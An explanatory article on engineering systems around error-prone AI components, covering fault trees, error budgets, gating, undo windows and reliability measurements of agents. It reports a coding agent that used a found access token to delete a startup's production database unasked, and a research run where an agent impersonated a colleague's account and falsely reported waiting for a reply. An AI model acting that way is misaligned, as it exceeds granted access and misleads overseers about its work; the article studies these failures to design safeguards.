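# Designing systems around the known errors of an AI component

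## Designing around a component that makes errors

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Examples include the perception network that detects pedestrians in a car's camera images and the language-model agent that reads a request and then issues commands to other software. Better training makes such a component's errors rarer but does not eliminate them. Where those errors could lose money or kill people, engineers also design the rest of the system so that the remaining errors do little harm. They can restrict the component's permissions, delay its commands, limit the vehicle's speed, or put a second sensor on a doorway.

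### A wrong output and a harmful outcome

Kästner's *Planning for Mistakes*, a chapter of a textbook on building software with machine learning, uses a driverless light railway like the one in London's Docklands as its running example. A vision model on the train detects obstacles on the track. A false alarm delays passengers, while a missed obstacle may lead to a death. A miss can kill someone only if a person is on the track, and such railways reduce that chance with a fence along the line and platform screen doors that open only when a train is in the station.

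The train's doors have the same structure on a smaller scale. They can trap a passenger only if the vision model misses the person in the doorway and the door's pressure sensor also fails, or if an operator has manually overridden the safety systems. Kästner draws this as a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a harm to the combinations of events that could cause it. A designer can seldom remove "the model is wrong" from the tree, but can add events that must also happen before anyone gets hurt, such as the failure of a pressure sensor, or remove avoidable events. For example, if the doors close whenever the sensor's software crashes, the designer can make them stay open instead.

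In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* describes the incident from the perspective of Railway, the company that hosted the data. While working on an unrelated problem, the agent found an access token on the user's machine and, without being asked to delete anything, used it to send Railway a single command to delete a storage volume. Railway's servers carried out the command immediately, with no way to undo it. If a person had deleted the same volume through Railway's web dashboard, the deletion would have waited 48 hours, and the customer could have cancelled it. The token also gave access to the whole account, although Railway offers tokens with narrower access.

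Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the outage at 30 hours. Railway later recovered the data and has since given its programming interface the same 48-hour delay as the dashboard. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model because one call could wipe a volume and its backups without confirmation. Crane and Railway each have an interest in how people tell this story. Crane said the backups were on the same volume as the live data, while Railway says they only looked unavailable. Both agree that the wrong output was a single command, and that the damage it could do depended on how it reached the server.

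Engineers of dependable computers have long distinguished errors from failures. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define an error as a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure as a departure from correct service as seen by the system's users. Many errors never cause a failure. In these terms, a wrong prediction is an error inside a larger system, and a collision that results from it is a failure. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) count an undesired outcome as a harm only if it is severe enough. A train that brakes for a plastic bag has failed to serve its passengers correctly, but the outcome is too minor to be a safety problem.

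Safety is a property of the whole system, and making one part more reliable can be a poor way to achieve it. Kästner's *Safety*, another chapter of the same book, borrows an illustration from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a tank of flammable gas less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure may be much higher and the explosion worse. A valve that releases gas early can make even a thin-walled tank safe. Like the thicker wall, a more accurate model makes failures rarer, but each remaining error can do as much damage as before.

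### Why engineers do not rely on a better model alone

The fullest recent treatment of the problem is the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by a committee of US experts. The best vision algorithm it cites labels 97.0 percent of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs. Safety-critical systems must often have an error rate no higher than 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania, who chaired the committee, said that people in machine learning may be happy with 95 or 97 percent, whereas "in safety-critical systems, we'd like errors of 10⁻⁹" (Frueh, 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*).

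An error rate of 3 percent is thirty million times higher than the target of one error in a billion. Even if new training methods cut errors by a factor of a thousand, the rate would still be thirty thousand times too high. The comparison is loose, because the 3 percent figure is for mislabelled photographs and the target is for a complete system. The study also describes the field as it stood at the end of 2024, and many useful tasks can tolerate far more errors than the target allows. Still, the committee concluded that existing machine-learning methods cannot reach the required rate alone, and that safety engineers must design systems that reach it even though the learned parts do not. Its simplest example is to add radar and lidar, which can work well when recognition from camera images fails.

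Some errors come from missing information rather than from training. A camera cannot see round a corner or behind another vehicle, and a distant shape in fog is ambiguous to anyone. Other errors come from training itself, which usually minimises the average error and so gives up accuracy on rare cases to gain it on common ones. Safety engineers, as the committee member Thomas Dietterich put it, worry about the worst case. Situations that no training set contained also keep arising on roads and in hospitals. Because a model's mistakes are not randomly scattered, a high average accuracy can hide a group of cases on which it fails every time.

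In its chapter on system engineering, the National Academies committee treats a component's accuracy target as a trade-off between the cost of collecting data, the error rate, and the cost and complexity of handling errors elsewhere in the design. At some point, for example, adding a pressure sensor costs less than obtaining another million labelled images.

Better models still help, because safeguards don't have to catch errors that training has removed. The committee also wants learned components to hold a verified accuracy throughout their operating domain, meaning the set of conditions in which the system may work. The study excludes purely digital systems such as chatbots, so applying its reasoning to software agents is an extension. The PocketOS case gives that extension some support. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's flagship model at the time, and a narrower token or a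 two-day delay would have prevented most of the damage to the company.

### Four kinds of safeguard

A safeguard is any part of the surrounding system that prevents, limits, detects or repairs the harm from a component's error. Safeguards differ in when they act and in how much a designer must know about the error to build them.

**Gates.** A gate is a check that an action must pass before it runs. It can be a fixed rule, another model or a person who clicks "confirm". For a software agent, the actions that matter are those that change something outside the agent, such as editing a file, making a payment or sending a message. The designer must be able to tell harmful actions from harmless ones in advance, from the command and its target, but does not need to know why the agent would go wrong. A command to delete a production volume is easy to recognise, but a wrong figure in an otherwise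 ordinary update to a customer's record is much harder to spot. Gates also stop some harmless actions, and Kästner warns that people who see too many prompts start to click them away blindly.

**Reversibility.** This safeguard applies after the action has run and works until the effects become permanent. That period, the undo window, is 48 hours at Railway. Similarly, a shop that lets a model choose clothes for its customers can offer free returns. The designer has to foresee very little, because restoring a database works the same way whatever led the agent to delete it. But the designer does need to know which effects can't be undone, such as a death on the tracks, and how long this kind of error goes unnoticed, since an undo window is useless if it closes before anyone looks.

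**Safety margins.** A safety margin is extra distance, time, money or scope that the system always holds back, whether or not the component is wrong, so that an error of the expected size does no harm. Varshney and Alemzadeh explain that in mechanical engineering, the safety margin is the difference between the greatest load a structure can bear and the load it was designed for, and the safety factor is the ratio of the two. The designer must know how large the error can be. If a distance estimate can be off by five metres, the train has to plan to stop at least five metres early. Margins can also widen as uncertainty grows. When a car's vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the National Academies committee would have the car slow down and, if the object is unfamiliar and looks able to move, keep well clear of it. For a database agent, the equivalent is a cap on how many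 records it can change in one go.

**Downstream checks with a fallback.** A downstream check tests the component's output or the effects of that output. Recognising a wrong prediction directly is usually hard (otherwise the system might not need the model), so these checks often look for a symptom instead. In one version of Kästner's train example, a learned model controls the speed and a gyro sensor measures whether the train is leaning dangerously in a curve. If it is, a separate controller brakes. Engineers call this arrangement doer and checker. The designer has to know what effects the error has and whether they can be detected early enough to act on. The system also needs a simpler, safer behaviour to fall back on, such as running slowly with longer distances to obstacles, because otherwise the check can only raise an alarm.

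Kästner's catalogue groups the strategies by technique rather than by when they act, but most of them fit one of these four kinds.

| Strategy in Kästner's catalogue | Example | Kind of safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | An operator confirms that the way is clear before the train leaves | Gate |
| Undoable actions | A user resets a thermostat that a model has set wrongly | Reversibility |
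| Guardrails | A list of banned words filters suggested email replies | Gate |
| Mistake detection and recovery | A controller brakes when the train leans too far | Downstream check with fallback |
| Redundancy | Radar, lidar and a thermal camera work alongside the vision model | Downstream check, where the system compares their outputs |
| Containment and isolation | Train control runs separately from on-board advertising | Safety margin, in the form of limited scope |

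The fit is imperfect because Kästner counts the detection of unusual inputs, such as very dark or blurred images, under detection and recovery, yet this check can send the system straight to its fallback before the model produces any output. The human in the loop also covers more than a gate. Following Geoff Hulten, who wrote a guide to machine-learning engineering, Kästner distinguishes systems that act by themselves, systems that prompt a user to accept or decline, and systems that rank or annotate information and leave the action to the user. A less forceful design gives a wrong prediction less direct effect, but it also saves people less work.

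### Where the approach comes from

The idea of designing around unreliable components is older than electronic computers. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, trace it to 1834, when Dionysius Lardner, writing about Charles Babbage's calculating engine, recommended that separate human computers do the same calculation, preferably by different methods. The parts in the electronic computers of the late 1940s were so unreliable that builders duplicated circuits and compared the results, or triplicated them and took a vote. Von Neumann supplied the theory in his lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), where he treated error as "an essential part of the process" rather than an outside accident. In 1967 Avižienis combined this use of spare parts to mask errors with detection, diagnosis and recovery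 in what he called fault-tolerant systems.

The later vocabulary separates fault prevention, which keeps faults out of a system, from fault tolerance, which avoids failures while faults are present. Training a better model is a form of prevention, while the four kinds of safeguard provide tolerance. Not all of the older techniques carry over to trained models. Voting among identical parts works when the parts break independently, but three copies of one trained model will generally give the same wrong answer to the same input.

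*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) was an early attempt to apply general safety engineering to learned components, and Varshney and Alemzadeh expanded it later that year. They adopted four strategies: eliminate the hazard (for example, by not using hydrogen in an airship), keep reserves, make failures safe (as a fuse does), and add procedures such as audits and training. Much of their advice still concerns the model. They recommend interpretable models, training objectives that allow for a mismatch between training data and real conditions, and a "reject option" by which the model declines to predict and a person takes over. Kästner's chapter, the clearest statement of the approach, puts more emphasis on everything outside the model. Kästner asks designers to treat the model as an unreliable component whose predictions may each be wrong, and to work out what the rest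 of the system will do when one is.

### The order of work

Kästner gives the standard sequence in safety engineering as four steps: identify the hazards, find their causes, devise a mitigation for each, and produce evidence that the mitigations work. With a learned component, the sequence depends more on numbers and starts with measurement. Engineers need to know the component's error modes (the recognisable ways it goes wrong and the conditions that trigger each one) and how often each occurs. Next they set an error budget, the rate of a given harm that the system's owner can tolerate, and divide it among the safeguards that must keep the harm within that rate. They can sensibly build the safeguards only after this, because the strictness of a gate or the length of an undo window depends on how much that safeguard has to reduce the rate of harm.

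Once the system is assembled, its builders test whether each safeguard performs as well in it as assumed in the budget. Someone then has to decide whether the result is good enough. If it is not, and no further safeguard would help, the remaining options are to improve the component or not use it for the task.

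## Measuring how the component fails

Designers need more than a success rate to design a safeguard. An agent that completes 90 percent of its tasks may fail the other 10 percent by sending a badly formatted reply or by deleting a database, and it may fail at the same kind of task every time. Designers therefore have to measure each error mode separately.

### What to record about each error mode

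| Property | What it decides |
|---|---|
| Frequency, per action and per task | How much harm the safeguards have to remove |
| Severity | How rare the harm has to become |
| Triggering conditions | Which cases a gate or a narrower operating domain should exclude |
| Duration | How large a safety margin has to be |
| Time until someone notices | How long an undo window has to stay open |
| Clustering | Whether a limit has to cover one error or a burst of them |

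Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, point out that turning a count of incidents into a rate requires recording the exposure, such as miles driven, hours worked or tool calls made. They approximate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity, but warn that severity in AI agents is often heavy-tailed, with most failures harmless and a few catastrophic. The average then depends mostly on whether a catastrophe happened to occur during the test, so it is safer to count failures at each level of severity separately. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) likewise recommends keeping the measures separate instead of combining them into one score, and adds measures of how often the agent recovers and how long it takes to return to safety.

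Pan and colleagues also give an example of clustering. Between December 2017 and November 2019, four companies testing self-driving cars in California reported 479 disengagements, or times when a car left autonomous mode. If these had been independent events around a smooth trend, the monthly counts would have varied about as much as in a Poisson distribution, the standard model for such counts. The counts for Cruise and Zoox did, but the variance was about twice as large as expected for Waymo and three times as large for Pony AI. Once Pan and colleagues accounted for the extra variance, they could no longer distinguish Waymo's apparent improvement from no change.

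Errors in AI agents can go unnoticed for most of a task. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had the language model Claude read 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and trace each failure to its earliest error. The median error occurred 18 percent of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and its symptom was 67 percent of the run's length. In 72 percent of the runs, the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, and in 88 percent of those no agent acted on it. These figures rest on Claude's judgements, and it rated its confidence as high for only 38 of the runs.

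In another run, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with the account still renamed. A ten-minute undo window would probably have expired before anyone noticed the change.

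### From a rate per action to a rate per task

Suppose each action goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others. All n actions in a task then go right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 percent and 100 actions, that chance is about 63 percent. At the same error rate, a task with 69 or more actions is more likely than not to contain an error.

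| Error rate per action | 10 actions | 100 actions | 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If each of a task's n actions has an independent probability p of error, the share of tasks with at least one error is about n times p when that product is small. An owner who can tolerate an error in one out of every 100 tasks, each with 100 actions, therefore needs an error rate of about one in 10,000 actions. The share of tasks that fail will be lower than the share with errors if the agent notices and corrects some of its mistakes.

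The formula also assumes that every action carries the same risk. Suppose instead that 90 percent of tasks are entirely safe, and that each action in the other 10 percent has a 10 percent chance of going wrong. The average is still 1 percent per action, but only about 10 percent of 100-action tasks contain an error, and those contain about ten errors each. A limit sized for two wrong payments per task would cover most tasks if the risk were uniform, but almost none of the risky tasks in this example.

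In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) compared the formula with real agents by giving 19 models chains of up to 20 jobs that involved calls to simulated web services. Multiplying the success rates of the separate jobs predicted that agents would complete 41 percent of the 20-job chains. They completed 74 percent, or 61 percent if the chains that no model ever passed are included. Part of the gap may exist because the test gave agents fewer chances to fail than the formula assumes. The grader checked only the final result and the earlier jobs it depended on, and successful runs used a median of 14 calls for 20 jobs.

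If one error makes the next more likely, as Wang and colleagues describe, an error rate measured on short tasks will be too low for long ones. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, treats independent compounding as a useful null model, not a confirmed law. According to the survey, real outcomes tend to be either fine or badly derailed. Where it is practical to run whole tasks, testers should measure the task rate directly and use the formula as a rough check.

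### How much a small sample can show

In a test covered in the section on gating actions, a check missed 9 of 52 harmful cases. That is a miss rate of 17 percent, but another 52 cases would probably give a different count. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 30 percent, and intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95 percent of repeated samples. If the component attempts 1,000 harmful actions a year, between 90 and 300 of them could get past the check, and a cautious designer plans for 300. Testing ten times as many cases, with the same proportion of misses, would narrow the interval to about 14 to 21 percent.

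A test that finds no errors does not prove that the error rate is zero. (Likewise, a run of failures does not prove that an agent can never succeed, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes.) If the true rate is p, then n independent trials all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95 percent upper bound on the error rate of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This is called the rule of three. The bound is about 6 percent after 52 clean trials and 1 percent after 300. Showing that the error rate is below one in a billion this way would take three billion clean trials.

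Both calculations need independent cases, and repeated runs of one task are not independent. Wan and colleagues ran each model 55 times on their full-length chains, but in only eleven simulated environments, with five runs in each. They calculated that treating the 55 runs as independent would have made the confidence intervals about half as wide as they should be.

### Mistakes that are not random

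In *Planning for Mistakes*, Kästner objects to using probabilities to reason about model errors at all. Engineers can calculate with probabilities for the steel axles of a train because whether one axle breaks has little to do with whether another does. A trained model fails on particular inputs, and usually fails again when given the same input. If one person in 10,000 on the track uses a wheelchair, an obstacle detector could miss every wheelchair user and still be right 99.99 percent of the time. Attackers make the problem worse because they can look for inputs on which the model fails. Kästner therefore advises designers not to expect to know how often the model will make mistakes.

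In recent tests, agents' success rates varied by type of task, which an overall average would hide. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which consists of multi-stage analytical tasks, the model GLM-5.3-Flash made every decision correctly on all three attempts for 31 percent of the tasks in one class, and for none of the 18 tasks in another. On one class of tasks, 11 of 13 agents never achieved this. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that handle business records, found that every model's success rate was 8.8 to 20 percentage points lower on tasks with policy constraints than on the others.

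The best reply to Kästner is to measure the error rate separately under each condition that might matter, and to size the safeguards for the worst one. Kaindl and Kramer suggested in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) that a classifier's error rate could vary with its operating context, much as a hardware part's failure rate varies with temperature. They proposed using an upper bound on that rate in the analysis of each hazard. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), Dong, Huang and colleagues weight errors by how often each kind of input occurs in use. That is right for estimating total harm, but it gives almost no weight to a rare group, so designers need the error rate for the worst condition too.

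Measuring by condition takes more data. If testers spread 300 trials without a failure evenly over ten conditions, each condition gets 30, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1 percent to about 10 percent. The method also covers only the conditions the team thinks to list, so a team that overlooks wheelchair users would not test for them. Kästner's objection therefore holds for untested conditions, where the designer has to assume that the component may fail every time and rely on safeguards such as platform doors, which work regardless of the model's errors.

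### Counting only the errors that can cause a crash

In automated driving, ordinary accuracy scores count every perception error, although many are harmless, such as failing to detect a distant car. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) proposed deriving the requirements on perception from driving situations and their crash risk. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to measure perception errors by situation, which counts only hazardous misperception patterns. Each pattern pairs a driving situation with the sequences of misperceptions that could cause a crash in it. A pattern's crash risk is the product of three numbers: how often the situation arises, how often the misperceptions then occur, and how often they lead to a crash.

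Salay and colleagues use the example of a car that approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h. The car's detector processes ten laser scans, or frames, a second. Using physics and simulation, they found that braking has to be interrupted for at least 0.48 seconds, or five frames, to cause a crash. The car's tracking software also keeps an object in memory until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. A crash therefore requires at least 14 missed frames out of the 55 or fewer in the approach.

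They then tested the detector on recorded scenes with a car ahead, and used the upper bound on the miss rate to calculate the chance of 14 or more misses.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate per frame | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper bound on that rate, at 99% confidence | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Resulting chance of 14 or more misses | about 1 in 87,000 | about 1 in 490 |
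| Largest estimated share of all scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |

Crowded scenes contribute 89 percent of the total bound because the sample of them was small, even though they are rare and the detector did slightly better in them. If the true miss rate were the measured 4.5 percent, the same formula would give 14 misses a chance of about one in ten million. The 11 percent bound may be too low, because it relies on an approximation that is poor with only three misses. An exact calculation gives about 15 percent, which would raise the chance of 14 misses to more than 3 percent. Testing more crowded scenes could lower the bound without any change to the detector.

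For this one pattern, the final bound is about one crash per 5,000 kilometres at the speed limit. That rate would be far too high for a real car, but the calculation is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes a stopped car at every intersection and a crash every time the detector misses 14 frames.

In another respect the calculation is too optimistic, because it treats missed frames as independent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails for unusual cars, since a detector that misses such a car in one frame is likely to miss it in every frame. Their total bound is equivalent to 14 misses occurring in about one approach out of 10,000. If one stopped car in 10,000 were of a type that the detector never recognised, that type alone would reach the bound. Clustering increases the danger here because a crash takes many errors in one approach, whereas it reduced the number of affected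 tasks in the earlier example, where a single error was enough to affect a task.

The same way of counting could apply to software agents. A mistaken delete command would count if it targeted the only copy of a customer's records, but not if it targeted a disposable test folder.

### Measurements of AI agents

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report the broadest measurements of agents in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and on 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench whose answer keys had been checked for errors. Each agent attempted each task five times under identical conditions. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed data formats, or gave each tool call a 20 percent chance of failing.

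An agent's consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of its attempts that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds in four of five attempts scores 0.36. In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, agents' average scores across tasks range from 0.55 to 0.87. An earlier range of 30 to 75 percent, reported in *New Paper* by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, came from a faulty formula that gave zero to every task with mixed results. A high score can reflect consistent failure, as with the least accurate agent, which completed 16.7 percent of its tasks and scored 0.80.

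Two agents with the same average can therefore need different safeguards. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) reports how often models succeed on one attempt at a task and how often they succeed on all eight attempts. The last column below shows what the success rate on all eight attempts would be if every task were equally hard and every attempt independent.

| Model | One attempt | All eight attempts | All eight, if equally hard and independent |
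|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% | 5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 31% | 4% |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 0% | under 0.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 18% | under 0.1% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeds reliably on some tasks and fails on most of the others, so a designer could try to identify the tasks it handles well and use it only for those. Kimi K3's successes are scattered across tasks, so there is no set of tasks on which a designer could trust a single run. Running it several times and comparing the answers could expose some of its errors.

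How consistently an agent succeeds also depends on the work. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested agents on 507 business tasks, with 20 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58 percent of single attempts and on all 20 attempts for 47 percent of tasks. On FinancialAuditBench, the same model succeeded on 44 percent of single attempts and on all eight attempts for 13 percent of tasks. A published consistency score is therefore a poor substitute for running the agent repeatedly on the tasks it will actually do.

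**Severity.** Rabanser and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, check the record of each run for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount or access to an account without an identity check. The 15 agents in the tracker broke no rules in 67 to 99 percent of tasks, and newer models broke fewer rules. On τ-bench, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. The researchers kept these results out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 percent. The scores depend on the judging model and on the single software setup used for each benchmark. The newest models in the study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors.

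**Predictability.** After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. These ratings are well calibrated if, for example, tasks rated at 80 percent succeed about 80 percent of the time. Calibration has improved in recent models. A safeguard that steps in when confidence is low depends instead on failures receiving lower ratings than successes. The tracker reports how often a randomly chosen success had a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5, and the agents scored between 0.54 and 0.75.

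Combining an agent's confidence ratings over many steps can make them less accurate. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) found that multiplying the ratings from all the steps together raised the average gap between confidence and success from 0.16–0.20 per step to 0.36–0.53 for the whole run. A method that learned from past runs how to combine the same ratings removed most of that error. A team should test such a method on its own tasks before letting an agent skip checks when it reports high confidence.

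## Setting an error budget for each safeguard

To turn an error budget into requirements, designers trace each harm back to the errors that could cause it, then calculate how well each safeguard has to perform. For a gate, the requirement is a maximum miss rate.

### Tracing a harm back to its causes

Dong and colleagues find the harms by adapting the hazard and operability study, a method from the chemical industry. A team writes down what the system should do, then uses guide words such as "no", "too much" and "too little" to think of ways it could do something else. Their example is an underwater robot that inspects pipelines and power cables. It has to find every pipeline and cable, avoid collisions, keep a minimum distance and dock safely. For an agent that removes duplicate customer records, the team might use "too much" to ask whether it could also delete the originals, and "no" to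 ask whether it could report a deletion it never made.

The team then connects causes and consequences in a fault tree with the harm at the top. If the harm requires several independent events, their probabilities multiply, and if any one of several rare events is enough, their probabilities roughly add. Suppose that, when a passenger is standing in a train's doorway, the vision model misses them 1 time in 1,000, the pressure sensor independently fails 1 time in 1,000, and an operator has overridden both 1 time in 100,000. The model and the sensor fail together 1 time in a million, so the override accounts for about 91 percent of the risk, and even a perfect model would reduce the risk by only about 9 percent.

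Designers can work up the tree from measured error rates to a rate of harm, or down from a tolerable rate of harm to a requirement for each part. Many combinations of requirements meet the same target, so Dong and colleagues recommend trying several and choosing the most practical. If the learned component can't meet its requirement, the team retrains it or improves another part, and repeats the calculation. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) adds that parts which don't use machine learning can reduce what is required of the learned component. A person who supervises the component can do the same, but designers should allow for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

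### Layer-of-protection analysis

Chemical companies developed layer-of-protection analysis in the 1990s to decide how many safeguards a plant needs. Before that, the loudest or most persistent person sometimes decided, according to the Center for Chemical Process Safety's handbook *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001).

The method covers one accident scenario at a time. Analysts following the steps set out by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) estimate how often the scenario's starting event occurs. They multiply that by the probability that each protective layer fails when needed, which for a gate is its miss rate. If the result is above the tolerable frequency, they consider another layer. For example, if a fuel tank's level control fails once every ten years, and each of two independent layers fails one time in ten, the tank overflows about once every thousand years.

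For an AI agent, the starting event is a harmful action. Its frequency is the number of actions multiplied by the share that are harmful. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, a British guide that applies the method to petrol tanks, calculates the frequency of human errors the same way.

Under the guide, a safeguard counts as a layer only if it is effective, independent and auditable. An effective layer must detect the problem, decide what to do and act in time. An alarm alone doesn't qualify, and neither would a log of an agent's deletions that nobody reads while they can still be undone. AIChE's requirements also include access security and the management of later changes. Both matter for agents, because an agent with broad permissions might be able to switch off a safeguard, and a new version of a model can change a gate's miss rate. Pan and colleagues want operating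 rules turned into permissions and gates that the agent cannot waive, a standard that a prompt instruction not to delete data would fail.

Multiplying failure rates works only if the layers fail independently of one another and of the starting event. In the simplest form of the analysis, two layers that share a sensor, a valve or an operator count as one. *Evaluating Protection Layers That Are Not Independent* (2008) points out that even layers with separate parts may rely on the same electricity supply or sit where one fire could disable both. Software has the same problem when a backup is on the same volume as the live data, or when a gate runs on the same model as the agent. The section on checking outputs also covers shared failures.

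Engineers often multiply failure probabilities without showing that the safeguards are independent. In 2005 a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot in England overflowed and the vapour exploded. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 analyses that operators of similar sites had submitted to the British safety regulator. Many failed to show that their layers of protection were independent. One company claimed failure probabilities of 40 percent for a manual shutdown, 30 percent for an alarm and 42 percent for an automatic valve, which multiply to about 5 percent. But the alarm relied on a tank gauge whose failure was also one of the starting events. When the gauge fails, the alarm fails too, which makes the combined failure probability more than three times as high.

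Designers can calculate the combined effect of layers that are not fully independent. Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, multiply the effects of an AI agent's controls only when those effects are roughly separate, and model overlapping controls jointly. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, use conditional probabilities, so each layer's figure depends on what happened at the layers before it. For two checks on the same action, this means measuring the second check's miss rate on the harmful actions the first one missed.

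Suppose one check misses 10 percent of harmful actions and another misses 20 percent. If their misses are independent, 2 percent of harmful actions get past both. If the second check misses everything the first one misses, 10 percent get past both, and the second check adds nothing. A designer can't determine from the separate miss rates which case is closer to the truth.

### Choosing a tolerable rate

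Hawkins and colleagues name three sources for a tolerable rate: the performance of an existing system, published safety standards, and the views of people who know the setting, including users. Dong and colleagues list principles that regulators already use:

- French law requires a new railway system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones.
- The US Food and Drug Administration requires new medical devices to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market.
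- British law requires operators to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, given the cost and effort of reducing it further.
- Another principle compares the added risk with the natural death rate of the population group in which that rate is lowest.

Dong and colleagues consider average human performance, such as deaths per mile driven, a promising benchmark for many learned systems. When they wrote, there was no commonly accepted way to certify such systems.

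Standards usually set stricter limits for more severe harms. Rabanser and colleagues note that aviation certification classifies failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and sets a target probability for each class. The British fuel-storage guide gives similar limits for environmental harm.

| Severity | Example | Acceptable if rarer than | Unacceptable if more frequent than |
|---|---|---|---|
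| Catastrophic | Serious contamination of groundwater | Once in 1,000,000 years | Once in 10,000 years |
| Severe | People need hospital treatment | Once in 1,000,000 years | Once in 100 years |
| Significant | Numerous public complaints | Once in 10,000 years | Once in 10 years |
| Noticeable | One or two public complaints | Once in 100 years | About 10 times a year |

Between the two limits, the operator has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. For severe harm the limits differ by a factor of 10,000, so even a published standard can leave most of the decision to the operator. These numbers don't apply directly to an agent that manages a database, but its owner can also set a separate limit for each level of severity.

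Whoever sets a tolerable rate also has to specify which harm it covers, who suffers it, and which sources count towards it. Chambers and colleagues found several analyses that left this unclear, including one that applied a single figure to environmental, financial and safety risks without specifying whether it covered one tank or the whole site. The same ambiguity could arise with agents. If a company runs 50 agents and allows each one severe loss every 24 months, it should expect about two severe losses a month in total.

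The rate also needs to be in a real unit, such as money or injuries. The risk scores that Karim and colleagues calculate for a warehouse robot and a banking agent are useful for comparing designs, but they don't correspond to either, so an owner could not compare them with a limit on losses per year.

### Who should set it

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines risk tolerance as the level of risk that an organisation, a regulator or society considers acceptable. Which of them should set that level depends on who would be harmed. A company can reasonably choose how often to risk its own money. If the agent handles customers' records, the customers have a claim to be consulted, or at least to know the accepted level of risk before they sign a contract. If strangers could die, as on a road or a railway, a regulator should decide.

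The team that builds the component should not set the rate, because it has an interest in choosing one that its product can meet. Hawkins and colleagues treat acceptable risk targets as an input that developers receive from domain experts or regulations. Engineers can still explain what it would take to meet each target, and the people who set the rate will need to know that.

### A worked example

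In this illustrative example, an AI agent makes 10,000 state-changing actions a month in a company's databases. On average, five of them would cause a severe loss if nothing stopped or repaired them. Of those five, 4.5 are reversible, such as deleting a table that has a separate backup, and 0.5 are irreversible, such as sending confidential records to a stranger. The owner can tolerate one unrepaired severe loss every 24 months, or 0.0417 a month, and allots half of that to reversible actions and half to irreversible ones.

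Every action passes through a gate that misses 17 percent of the harmful ones, the same rate as in the earlier test of 52 cases.

| | Irreversible actions | Reversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions per month | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Harmful actions that pass the gate | 0.085 | 0.765 |
| Tolerable losses per month | 0.0208 | 0.0208 |
| Largest share of those passing the gate that may end in a loss | 24.5% | 2.7% |

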